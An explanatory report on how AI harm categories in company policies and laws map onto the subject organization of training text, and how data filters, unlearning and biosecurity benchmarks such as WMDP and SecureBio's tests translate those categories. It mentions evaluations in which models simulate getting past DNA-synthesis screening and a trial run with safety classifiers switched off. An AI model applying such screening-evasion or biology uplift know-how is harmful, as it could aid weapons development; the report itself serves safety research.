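# How AI harm categories map onto the organization of knowledge in training corpora

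## What do AI harm policies name, and in what terms?

AI harm categories are classes of misuse that laws and company safety policies single out. The usual ones are help with biological or chemical weapons and help with offensive hacking. Some laws and policies add radiological and nuclear weapons (all four weapon types together are abbreviated CBRN), large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the AI. Developers can try to keep a language model from giving such help at several stages, starting with the text it learns from. Hardly anyone who wrote or sorted that text was thinking about AI misuse.

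A university library has no single shelf for a policy category such as "help with biological weapons". Virology is with the life sciences, the treatment of infections with medicine, industrial production with chemical engineering, and the record of state weapons programmes with military history. Most of the books on each shelf have nothing to do with weapons, and much of the material that does is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. Journals, textbooks and much of the web are organized by similar subjects, so anyone applying the policy to actual text must first translate its category into those subjects.

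### The categories in current texts

Company frameworks came before the laws. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve developers with such a framework. The frameworks share the use of capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protections. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This probably explains why the headings agree as well as they do.

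OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its "High" threshold for the first is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Counterfactual assistance, commonly called uplift, is help beyond what the person could have had anyway. The "Critical" threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. OpenAI places nuclear and radiological threats in a lower tier, which it studies but does not track in the same way.

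Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has three misuse domains: CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation. Google defines the first as the risk of models "assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution" of a CBRN threat. The cyber definition uses the same sentence, with "cyber attack" in place of the CBRN threat.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, according to whether the weapons are novel. The lower threshold concerns non-novel weapons and people with modest training. The upper threshold concerns AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons.

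The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, names four risks: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's compliance document for the Code and for SB 53, uses nearly the same four headings. OpenAI (2026) says its older framework remains the foundation and the new document applies the relevant parts to legal requirements. The company therefore works with two lists, and nuclear weapons are fully included in the legal one but are a research topic in the older one.

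The policies differ much more in the magnitude of harm they specify than in their headings. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The statute lists expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon as one route to such an incident. OpenAI sets "severe harm" at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory number and uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats as an example. For novel weapons, it means events on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. An attack that killed a hundred people could therefore meet California's definition and fall well below OpenAI's, though it might rely on exactly the same virology as an attack large enough to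 meet both.

### The elements of a definition

Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons comes apart easily, and its pieces have counterparts in the other two frameworks.

| Element | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | OpenAI, High | Google, CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices": anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Low to medium resourced actors |
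| What they do | Create or obtain weapons, and deploy them | Create threats | Act out "reference scenarios" |
| Object | Chemical or biological weapons | Known biological or chemical threats | CBRN threats |
| Severity | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Degree of help | Significant | Meaningful | Uplift |
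| Baseline | None in the wording | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |

The criteria in the table don't let a librarian decide whether a single document, such as a review article on how a virus spreads between hosts, falls under the definition. The first line doesn't help, since an undergraduate and a professor can both read the article. The librarian can't determine the degree of help either, because the article may teach the undergraduate a great deal and the professor nothing. How much it adds also depends on what else was available, which is why OpenAI and Google each fix a baseline. Severity is a property of an event that has not happened. Purpose has no line in the table because the word "weapon" implies it. A pathogen becomes a weapon largely through what somebody intends to do with it, and a vaccine researcher may need the same article.

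The two remaining adjectives, "chemical" and "biological", do describe subjects, but each covers a whole science. A developer who used them as the boundary would exclude medicine as well as weapons.

The verbs, such as creating and deploying a weapon, refer to stages of a project, and each stage draws on several disciplines that exist for other reasons. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons lists some of these stages: "agent design, verification and validation, formulation, and dissemination". The threshold also concerns people more than documents. The relevant expertise belongs to a small number of specialists (Anthropic's footnote suggests hundreds), and the test is whether a well-funded team could do without them. Some of what these specialists know is presumably tacit, in which case no filter on documents would find it.

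Cybersecurity is the category defined most by what a model can do. OpenAI's definition covers tools and operations for both defence and offence, so the heading alone does not separate the harmful part. The Critical threshold does, without mentioning any field of knowledge. A model meets it if, given tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention", or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) concludes that the company's model Astra is the first to meet this threshold. That conclusion rests on evaluations of what Astra can do, and an inventory of its training data could not have established it.

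Two categories are partial exceptions. OpenAI's description of its biological and chemical category, as distinct from the thresholds inside it, is close to a subject heading: the ability to "accelerate and expand access to biological and chemical research". That description covers most of what a biology student would want from a model, and the thresholds then specify which part counts as harmful. The other exception is nuclear weapons, where governments have already separated some of the documents from the rest by classifying them. Classification also creates difficulties, and OpenAI refers to the complexity of handling classified information when it says it would consult the US government on nuclear risk.

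### Why the policies take this form

This drafting is deliberate. Google says its staff first identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then define the threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to take part. They start from the harm and consider subject matter late, if at all.

OpenAI sets five conditions for tracking a risk. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, evaluators must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must meet the severity threshold. The outcome must also be new, meaning that nobody could achieve it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021, and the damage must be immediate or impossible to remedy. A subject such as organic chemistry would make a poor unit because these conditions can apply only to what someone does with it.

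The other reason is durability, since a policy that listed techniques would go out of date as laboratories found new ones. A precise public list would also show people who want to cause harm what to study. Anthropic ran into a version of the first problem with its tests. In October 2024 it stopped tying its thresholds to evaluations specified in advance. It said that fixed tests may miss emerging risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

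Still, the wording has been less durable than this argument suggests. Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026 and revised the novel-weapons threshold again that May "to better track the threat model of concern", according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). A threshold added in March 2025 covered CBRN development by state programmes, but the current weapons thresholds name only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The broad headings last, but the definitions under them can change within months, after a finished model has already learned from text its developer chose under an earlier wording.

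### Where a category becomes a choice of texts or questions

A corpus is the text or other data on which a model trains. For a large language model, it can contain trillions of words from web pages, books, papers and computer code. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a stretch of text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. Over the whole corpus, the model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because all of these help with prediction.

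Pretraining involves no judgement about harm, so the algorithm treats a passage on vaccine production the same way as a passage on Roman law. What the model learns is spread across a great many parameters, so there is no single entry on biological weapons that an engineer could delete. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions and decline some requests, which mostly changes how it uses its knowledge.

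In data filtering, developers remove chosen documents or passages from the corpus before pretraining so that the model never learns from them. The corpus is too large for people to judge every document, so developers automate most of these decisions with keyword lists or a classifier, a smaller model that scores each text.

Precision and recall measure how well a filter works. Precision is the share of flagged documents that belong to the target category, and recall is the share of the target category that the filter flags. If a corpus holds 120 target documents and the filter flags 100 documents, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 60 per cent and its recall is 50 per cent. Before anyone can calculate either figure, someone has to decide which documents belong to the target. The policies give no rule for that decision, for the reasons shown in the librarian example above, so the people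 who label the examples have to supply one. Two teams could work from the same sentence in a policy, label different documents as belonging to the target, and both report high precision.

Unlearning alters a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. It requires two collections of data, a forget set representing the knowledge to remove and a retain set representing the knowledge to keep. The developer therefore has to translate a harm category into two selections of text. Both selections require judgement, since someone also has to decide which neighbouring parts of biology the model must still know. Researchers call it entanglement when the two sets share documents, concepts or parts of the model.

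Finally, a capability test gives a model questions or tasks to find out what it can do. Google's "early warning evaluations" target the specific threats and scenarios in its threat modelling and estimate how close a model is to a threshold. Testers have to choose questions to represent a harm category, and they often choose safer, related ones. WMDP, a public multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, covers such proxy knowledge, which is related to hazardous knowledge but less dangerous. Tests in one subject can also stand in for tests in another. OpenAI gives priority to biological evaluations because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. It uses the results as indicators for its combined biological and chemical category, so that category's threshold may rest largely on biological tests.

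The same translation comes up again once the model is in use, when developers such as Anthropic run classifiers on users' questions and the model's answers.

These points differ in how much of the original definition can be applied. A trial that compares people working with and without a model has real actors and a real baseline, though the organizers must substitute a harmless task for the weapon. A safeguard on live conversations can examine a user's request, which sometimes states a purpose. A pretraining filter has only the document's words, topic and perhaps source. It has no information about actor, intent or degree of help, so it must rely on features that authors, publishers and librarians created for other purposes.

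## How is knowledge arranged in the text that models learn from?

Most of the text in a modern corpus comes from the web and does not come sorted by subject. The usual source is Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Developers remove duplicates and junk, and for years few of them recorded which subjects remained. In 2025 two public projects labelled large parts of this text to help developers choose better training data, not to look for misuse. Their labels therefore give some idea of how web text divides up when people sort it for ordinary purposes.

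### Two public attempts to sort the web

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebOrganizer, which gives each web page one of 24 topics and, separately, one of 24 formats. The topic is the page's subject, and the format is the kind of page it is, such as a news article, a tutorial or academic writing. The team drafted broad headings from existing web directories and Wikipedia's categories, had a large language model apply them to sample pages, and revised them where the model's answers showed a problem. Each heading had to cover a reasonable share of the corpus, which all but rules out one as narrow as biological weapons.

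Running a large model over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team had it label about 80,000 pages, added a million labels from a smaller model, and trained a compact classifier to reproduce the labels. That classifier sorted 200 billion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). It agreed with the large model on 93.5 per cent of test pages where the large model was confident of the topic, though both models could be wrong about the same page.

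| WebOrganizer topic | Share of corpus | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 7.9% | Geopolitics, legislation, activism |
| Health | 6.5% | Medicine, wellness, veterinary science, nutrition |
| Science & Technology | 4.1% | Biology, chemistry, physics, mathematics, engineering |
| Crime & Law | 3.1% | Law enforcement |
| Software Development | About 2% | Algorithms, coding, web development |
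| Industrial | 1.7% | Manufacturing, mining, agriculture, chemicals |

None of the 24 topics is about weapons or misuse. Crime & Law seems closest, but it covers the legal system as well as offences. Another topic covers all of biology along with bridge-building and algebra. Each page also gets only one label, for its most prominent topic, so an account of a chemical attack could go under Crime & Law, Politics, History or Health, depending on what the writer emphasized.

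The formats don't isolate misuse either. The tutorial label, where someone worried about practical help might look first, includes cooking recipes and school lessons. Topic and format are also nearly independent. Wettig and colleagues measured about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (one gives no information about the other) to 1 (they duplicate each other).

They also used an algorithm to group pages by similar content, without giving it any headings. Its 24 groups matched the topics (0.46 on the same scale) much better than the formats (0.13), and using 576 groups hardly changed this. Division by subject therefore seems to be a property of the text itself as well as a convention among librarians.

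The shares in the table describe the cleaned web before developers select from it, and selecting for quality can change them a lot. Wettig and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu, a filter that keeps pages with high educational value, raised Science & Technology from 4.1 to 15.8 per cent and Health from 6.5 to 14.3 per cent. When they searched for the best training mixture for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, Science & Technology rose to 26.3 per cent. A developer who wants a knowledgeable model therefore has reason to add more text from the subjects that contain dual-use knowledge.

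The second project is much larger and its subject labels are finer. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust, Romanski and colleagues (2025) labelled 23.6 billion pages, or 24 trillion tokens. Every page has twelve kinds of label, including its subject, its type and the education a reader would need. The subject labels come from the Free Decimal Correspondence, a free scheme intended to be compatible with the Dewey Decimal system used in many libraries (Everybody's Libraries, *About the Free Decimal Correspondence*). Each added digit narrows the subject: 5 is science, 51 is mathematics and 512 is algebra. A page can have a second subject code if one is not enough.

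The method resembled WebOrganizer's. A 32-billion-parameter model labelled 104.6 million pages, and the team trained a model about a sixtieth of its size on a sample of those labelled pages. The small model then labelled the remaining pages in about a week on 512 processors.

In the sample that the larger model labelled, 7.5 per cent of pages had computer science and software codes and 0.5 per cent had mathematics codes. Hojel and colleagues also extracted a medical collection of 433 billion tokens, a little under 2 per cent of the total. Medicine's full share must be larger, because this collection includes only scholarly or reference pages that were technically sound and showed some reasoning.

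The finer the subject, the less reliable the label. The team measured this with a version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed rate of agreement, *Po*, for the rate expected by chance, *Pe*:

κ = (*Po* − *Pe*) / (1 − *Pe*)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If two annotators agree on 90 per cent of pages and chance alone would produce 50 per cent, kappa is 0.8. On randomly chosen pages, the 32-billion-parameter model's kappa against two stronger models was 0.88 for the first digit, 0.81 for the second and 0.64 for the third. The scoring was lenient because one shared code counted as agreement. Kappa between pairs of six human annotators was lower, ranging from 0.38 to 0.54 when averaged over subject and three other kinds of label.

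A harm category would need a finer distinction than the third digit provides. Virology is already a narrow subject, and the part that would help an attacker is narrower still, with a boundary that depends on purpose. If agreement keeps falling as fast as it does from the first digit to the third, labels for such a category would be unreliable even without disputes about what the policy means.

### Where "biological warfare" is on the shelf

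Library catalogues have a heading for biological warfare, which shows that a subject scheme can capture something close to a harm category when its makers set out to name one.

Medical libraries come closest to putting biological warfare beside microbiology. In the US National Library of Medicine's scheme for shelving medical books, "Biological warfare" is the last heading under microbiology, after bacteria, viruses, fungi and single-celled organisms (*Microbiology. Immunology*, 2026). Wroclaw Medical University's *Klasyfikacja angielska* (2025) lists viruses at QW 160–170 and biological warfare at QW 300 in the same scheme.

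The library's *Class Index* (2024) separates the microbiology of biological warfare from the public health response and from the military side, which goes to UG 447.8. Works on particular agents go with the agent or the disease. A librarian would also put a book on the virulence of one organism with that organism. The scheme therefore places the more specific biology with ordinary microbiology rather than under the warfare heading.

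General libraries put the two much further apart.

| Scheme | Virology and microbiology | Biological warfare |
|---|---|---|
| Medical library classification | Microbiology (QW) | End of the same class, with the military side in UG |
| Library of Congress Classification | Natural sciences (QR) | Military engineering (UG) |
| Dewey Decimal | Biological sciences (579) | Military science, within social sciences (355–359) |
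| Medical Subject Headings | Organisms | Social sciences, with a separate heading for agents |

OCLC, the library cooperative that maintains the Dewey Decimal system, lists microbiology and virology with botany and zoology. In the Library of Congress scheme, the number for biological warfare falls under "Attack and defense. Siege warfare". LibraryThing, a site where readers catalogue their books, lists histories of germ warfare with books on tanks and medieval sieges on its page *Kongressin kirjaston luokitus UG447.R498*.

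The books under these numbers mostly treat biological weapons as a historical, legal or defence problem. The Library of Congress' *Bioterrorism & Bio-Weapons*, a reading list from 2012, includes fourteen books. Four have call numbers in history, three in military engineering, three in crime and terrorism, three in medicine or public health, and one in bibliography. None has a call number in microbiology. A longer guide, the Library's *Chemical and Biological Warfare (CBW)*, adds international law, arms control and emergency response. It also includes two microbiology numbers, but both belong to books for general readers.

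Librarians compiled these lists for people researching the topic, so they don't show everything on the shelf. Still, a developer who used the heading as a filter would probably remove a lot of history and arms control, along with guidance for hospitals. The virology would remain, because librarians filed it elsewhere for good reasons.

Library of Congress cataloguers can also label a subject by purpose, which is closer to how policies define harm. They add the phrase "War use" to an ordinary subject, producing headings such as "Toxins—War use", which record the purpose and keep the topic under its scientific subject. This works only for books that discuss the purpose, and a toxicology textbook may not mention war.

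Medical Subject Headings, or MeSH, are labels that the National Library of Medicine applies to journal articles, and one article can have several. The library's *Biological Warfare* defines that heading as the use of biological agents in warfare, including their "malevolent use" against people, animals or plants. This is nearly a harm category, and it is in the social sciences branch. A separate heading, defined in the library's *Biological Warfare Agents* (2026), covers organisms and toxins used to cause disease or death in war. An ordinary paper on how one of these organisms spreads would normally get the organism's own heading, which is in the biological branch.

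MeSH headings have changed with events too. According to the library's *Bioterrorism* (2025), indexers put that subject under Biological Warfare from 1996 to 2000. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *Indexing the Events of September 11, 2001 and Bioterrorism for MEDLINE* (2001) announced new guidance after the attacks. The heading for agents dates only from 2008. Anyone using these labels to find examples for a filter would have to account for articles on the same subject having different headings in different decades.

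The closest match to a policy category is a class in the catalogue of DTIC, the US Defense Department's centre for technical reports. The class, "Chemical, Biological and Radiological Warfare", covers all of CBRN except nuclear. The catalogue's entry for biochemistry refers readers to this class for applications to biological warfare. Separating biochemistry from its use in warfare is practical in a defence library, where many reports state their military use, but few pages on the open web do so.

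### How a model picks up a fact

Librarians use a heading to decide where to shelve a whole book, but a language model learns from the words inside, and the same fact may appear in books on many shelves.

Researchers say that co-occurrence shapes what a model learns, meaning that the model learns links between words that appear together in its training text. Suppose the corpus contains many sentences about measles, some mentioning the rash, others the fever or the vaccine. Each passage in which "measles" and "rash" occur together adjusts the model's parameters slightly, usually in a similar direction. The parameters come to reflect the link between the two words, which the model needs to predict "rash" after a sentence about a child with measles.

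The same medical fact can appear in several kinds of text. A textbook might state it outright, while a school's letter to parents and a nineteenth-century novel only imply it. If a developer deletes the textbook, the model can still learn the fact from the other two, though it may learn it less precisely or need more examples.

Removing duplicates can still leave the same knowledge in many documents, because it finds only repeated wording. Hojel and colleagues began with 248.4 billion page captures from 101 snapshots of the web. Deleting exact copies left 91.7 billion, and deleting near copies within each snapshot left 70.5 billion. Two review articles that explain the same finding in different words both survive these steps, as do a lecture transcript and a forum answer based on those articles.

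Dangerous information also tends to appear in documents that are mostly about other things. A paper that mentions a dangerous property of a virus will usually spend most of its length on the methods, the patients and the earlier literature, and a model learns from all of it. Deleting the paper from the corpus removes all of that material along with one mention of the property.

### Concentrated, spread and combined knowledge

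How much a developer can achieve by deleting documents depends on how the knowledge is arranged in the corpus. There are three cases, though real examples often mix them.

Some knowledge appears in only a few documents. The findings of an obscure committee report might exist only in the report and two articles that quote it. A developer who finds all three can keep the findings out of the corpus while losing almost nothing else. Finding them is the hard part, because a filter with 90 per cent recall could miss the most important one.

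Other knowledge is spread across a field. Textbooks, papers, news reports and public health leaflets all explain how vaccines prompt an immune response. Removing that knowledge would mean removing much of the text on immunology, and some of it would still remain in pages not labeled as immunology.

Mathematics illustrates how large that remainder can be. Hojel and colleagues' mathematics code caught 98 per cent of the pages they tested from 42 websites, which they had hand-picked as almost wholly mathematical. They also labelled FineMath 3+, which other researchers had built with a classifier that looked for mathematical content wherever it occurred. Only 61.9 per cent of those pages had mathematics as a first or second subject. Many of the rest were under physics or economics.

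Some of the pages in FineMath 3+ may contain little mathematics, so the missing 38 per cent isn't an exact measure of failure. But the comparison shows that recall depends on where the test documents come from, because specialist material is easiest to find on specialist sites. A developer who tested a biology filter only on virology journals could get a similarly high score even if the filter missed much of the virology in medical, agricultural and news pages.

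The third case is an ability that comes from combining fields. Predicting how fast an infection will spread through a city takes some knowledge of epidemiology, mathematics and how people travel. A model that has learned these parts may be able to combine them when a user asks, even if no document contains the whole prediction. Each part also has many other uses.

Many of the abilities described in the company policies are of this last kind, including those in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons and OpenAI's highest cyber threshold. Deleting documents can weaken such an ability only by weakening one of its ingredients, so a developer would have to find an ingredient the model can do without. A model that reasons better also needs to have read fewer of the connecting steps.

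The subject labels cannot distinguish these cases. A concentrated fact about a virus and a widely known one would both get the code for virology, and a combined ability would get no code.

### A policy category applied to research grants

US officials faced a similar sorting problem in 2025, with research projects instead of web pages. In May, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new property or strengthens an existing one. Most of this research has nothing to do with making a disease worse.

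The order defined the dangerous part by its results. The definition covered work on infectious agents or toxins that could make them more harmful or more transmissible, if the work might have significant consequences for society and sought or achieved one of seven outcomes, such as resistance to useful treatments or a change in the hosts an agent can infect. The definition applies across diseases and methods, much as the AI policies apply across subjects.

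The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, asked the institutions it supports to identify affected projects by the end of June. Press reports in July said the agency had flagged more than 40 projects as possible matches, including work on tuberculosis. Some researchers objected that flagged projects were ordinary disease studies and posed no such danger.

People could disagree about tuberculosis research, for example. Drug resistance is one of the main obstacles to treating the disease, so scientists have a medical reason to study how resistance arises. An official might think a project description matches the list of outcomes, while a specialist reading the same description might reply that the experiment could not plausibly have significant consequences for society, which the definition also requires.

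The NIH supports tens of thousands of projects, so those it flagged were a small fraction of one per cent. That is some evidence that the most worrying experiments are rare, but it is a poor guide to how much text a filter should remove. The order covered a particular kind of experiment, not the published background that such experiments build on. The reviewers also had more information than any filter does, because a grant application states what the scientists intend to do and why, and officials could ask the scientists about it.

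## What do tests written for a harm category measure?

The officials who sorted research grants had to classify existing projects, and training filters have to classify existing documents, but test writers can compose questions to fit the harm category. A question that directly tested dangerous knowledge would reveal some of it to anyone who read the test, so public tests measure that knowledge indirectly.

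WMDP is the best-known test written for harm categories. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions: 1,520 in biology, 412 in chemistry and 2,225 in cybersecurity. A later release has 3,668. The team wanted a public test because companies' tests were private and covered only a few routes to harm. It also needed a test for trying out an unlearning method. Other researchers have since used the biology papers behind the questions as examples of what a training filter should catch. Much of the research on safeguards now uses WMDP as its working definition of a harm category.

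### From threat model to question

The team began with threat models, which are accounts of what an attacker would have to do and where an AI model might help. The one for biology covers a project from the idea through design, construction and testing to release, and the one for chemistry covers the steps from obtaining materials to using the weapon.

Li and colleagues then looked for material from these stages that was safe enough to publish. They sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard.

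| Level | Example in biology | What a developer should do with it |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | The role of mitochondria in a cell | Keep it |
| Expert knowledge related to the hazard | Expert-level virology | Measure it with WMDP, and remove it |
| The hazard itself | Instructions for a biological weapon | Remove it indirectly, by removing the level above |

For this to work, the middle level has to be closely tied to the hazard. The team chose knowledge that is a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of the hazardous kind. A precursor is an earlier step on the same path, such as published research on enhancing viruses, which precedes the creation of a new one. A neighbor is close in subject. Questions about making chemicals, for example, range from harmless to very dangerous, so the team wrote some near the boundary. A component is one part of the hazard, such as one piece of software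 in a cyber weapon.

A model that lacks an essential component should struggle with anything that needs that component. Not knowing a neighbour is weaker evidence that a model will struggle, since it could know one of two similar things and not the other.

The biology questions cover six topics: dual-use virology, bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics and easy editing, enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, viral vector research, and expanding access. Only bioweapons and bioterrorism is named for a misuse, and scientists have ordinary careers in four of the others. Viral vector research accounts for 345 of the 1,520 questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge its value for gene therapy but judged that wide public access to it would bring little benefit and could do harm, though a hospital developing such therapies might disagree. In chemistry, 130 of the 412 questions test general knowledge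 of the relevant materials. Although the threat models started from harm, many of the topics in the resulting questions match subject headings that a library would use.

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, each with four possible answers, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each question. The work cost more than $200,000. The team dropped anything that experts flagged as sensitive. In biology and chemistry, where most of the concerns arose, two more specialists checked each question for sensitive content. With help from outside lawyers, the team then checked the whole set against US export controls, which cover some technical information as well as goods.

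The test omits some areas. The team added nothing about releasing a pandemic agent beyond what its questions on historical cases covered, and it notes that nobody could safely list every area of dual-use biology in public.

The review removed 122 sensitive biology questions, which the team kept as a private test. Two models, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. The result suggests that the public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive questions of the same type. But both sets came from the same project and share a format, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a person could do with the model's help.

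### What a score implies

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge it would need to help with misuse, but a high-scoring model isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to put the knowledge together in the right sequence.

Inferring a real-world harm from a high score requires several assumptions. The model's correct answers must come from knowledge of the material, and that knowledge must extend to related material that is more hazardous. The model must be able to turn this knowledge into a workable plan and must not refuse to share it. The user must be able to carry out the plan, and must have been unable to cause the harm without the model.

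Even right answers are unreliable evidence of knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology part of WMDP, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate *g*. Its score *s* is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, which gives:

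*k* = (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

If a model scores 50 per cent and guesses at random when it can't answer, it has the knowledge to answer a third of the questions. If it picks the longest answer instead, the same score implies only about 7 per cent, assuming the shortcut works as well on those questions as on the others. At a score of 80 per cent the two estimates are closer, at 73 and 63 per cent. The shortcut therefore distorts middling scores most, and such scores are common among the small models that researchers use to study filtering and unlearning.

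O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the test. For the first, they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, which has 1,076 questions, they give the model the question without the list of options and measure the probability it assigns to each answer as a continuation.

Scores may also partly reflect memory. Li and colleagues point out that many biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model might recognize a finding without understanding it. GPT-4, then a leading model, scored 81.6 per cent on WMDP biology but only 58.2 per cent on the virology part of MMLU, which the team describes as introductory. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but it is odd that GPT-4 did so much better on the expert-level questions.

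A low score also doesn't show that a model is safe, because the model can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues built another test of 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Models trained on filtered data did well on it when given the relevant abstract. The team adds that a person with the same search tool could find the paper directly, so the model's extra help may be small. That seems right for a single fact, but less so when a model can find dozens of papers and work out how they fit together.

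### Tests of laboratory knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, divides the category by practical work more than by topic. Its questions concern what to do when laboratory work with viruses goes wrong, and many include an image. The writers aimed for practical problems whose answers nobody could find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, consider the test much more informative than WMDP, whose questions they often find similar to a science quiz.

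The scoring is also harder to exploit. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a format in which each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no others. Tossing a coin for each statement would give a 1 in 16 chance of getting a four-statement question right and a 1 in 1,024 chance for a ten-statement question.

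Reflection AI develops Beam, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download. The company compared Beam with twelve other open models on several of SecureBio's tests, which cover areas of biology that vary in how closely they relate to weapons. For the virology test, it used only the 107 questions without images, out of 279 in the July 2026 version.

| Test | What it covers | Questions used | Human experts | Beam | Best model | Beam's rank of 13 |
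|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory biology | 200 | About 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% | 8th |
| World-Class Biology | Research problems with written answers | 96 | About 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 8th |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with viruses | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% | Joint 3rd |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of biosecurity concern | 100 | About 31% | 61% | 61% | 1st |

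Beam ranks in the middle of the group on general biology but first on dangerous pathogens, so a model's rank can depend on how a test draws the boundary. The order at the top is not very reliable, though, because five models scored within one percentage point of each other on the pathogen test.

All 13 models beat the human reference on that test by at least 17 points. Reflection AI nevertheless rates Beam's effect on biological weapons risk as limited, presumably in part because it compared Beam with models that people can already download. A high-scoring model adds little to the danger if equally knowledgeable models are already available.

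### Tasks with several steps

Reflection AI also tested the models as agents, which can write code and use tools over many steps. One task was to design DNA fragments on a computer. The other was a simulated attempt to get past the safety screening that DNA suppliers carry out. Beam came eleventh on both, although it had come first on knowledge of pathogens. It averaged 82.1 per cent on the design task and 27.9 per cent on the screening task. Each task had only ten cases. Nobody ordered or assembled any DNA, so a good result shows only competent work on a computer.

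Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model could replace scarce specialists, which requires a different kind of test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had experts spend up to 16 hours with the model on two stand-in projects, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other on rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the company's system card, the report that accompanies a new model.

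Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the newer model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, meaning the plans mostly would not have worked. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. No comparison group worked without the model, so the time savings are only estimates by graders and participants.

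Outsiders often have little information about such tests. Ho and Berg describe an earlier Anthropic trial in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The company treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk, but people using only the internet already scored 25 per cent. Five times that is 125 per cent, and Anthropic had published neither the marking scheme nor the range of possible scores. A company that keeps its test private can include more of the dangerous material, but outsiders then can't check what the test measured.

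### A trial with novices

A more direct test of whether a model helps people is to give it to some and not others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

The organizers assigned 76 of them at random to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, then up to 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory.

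The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was a harmless stand-in of a type common in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

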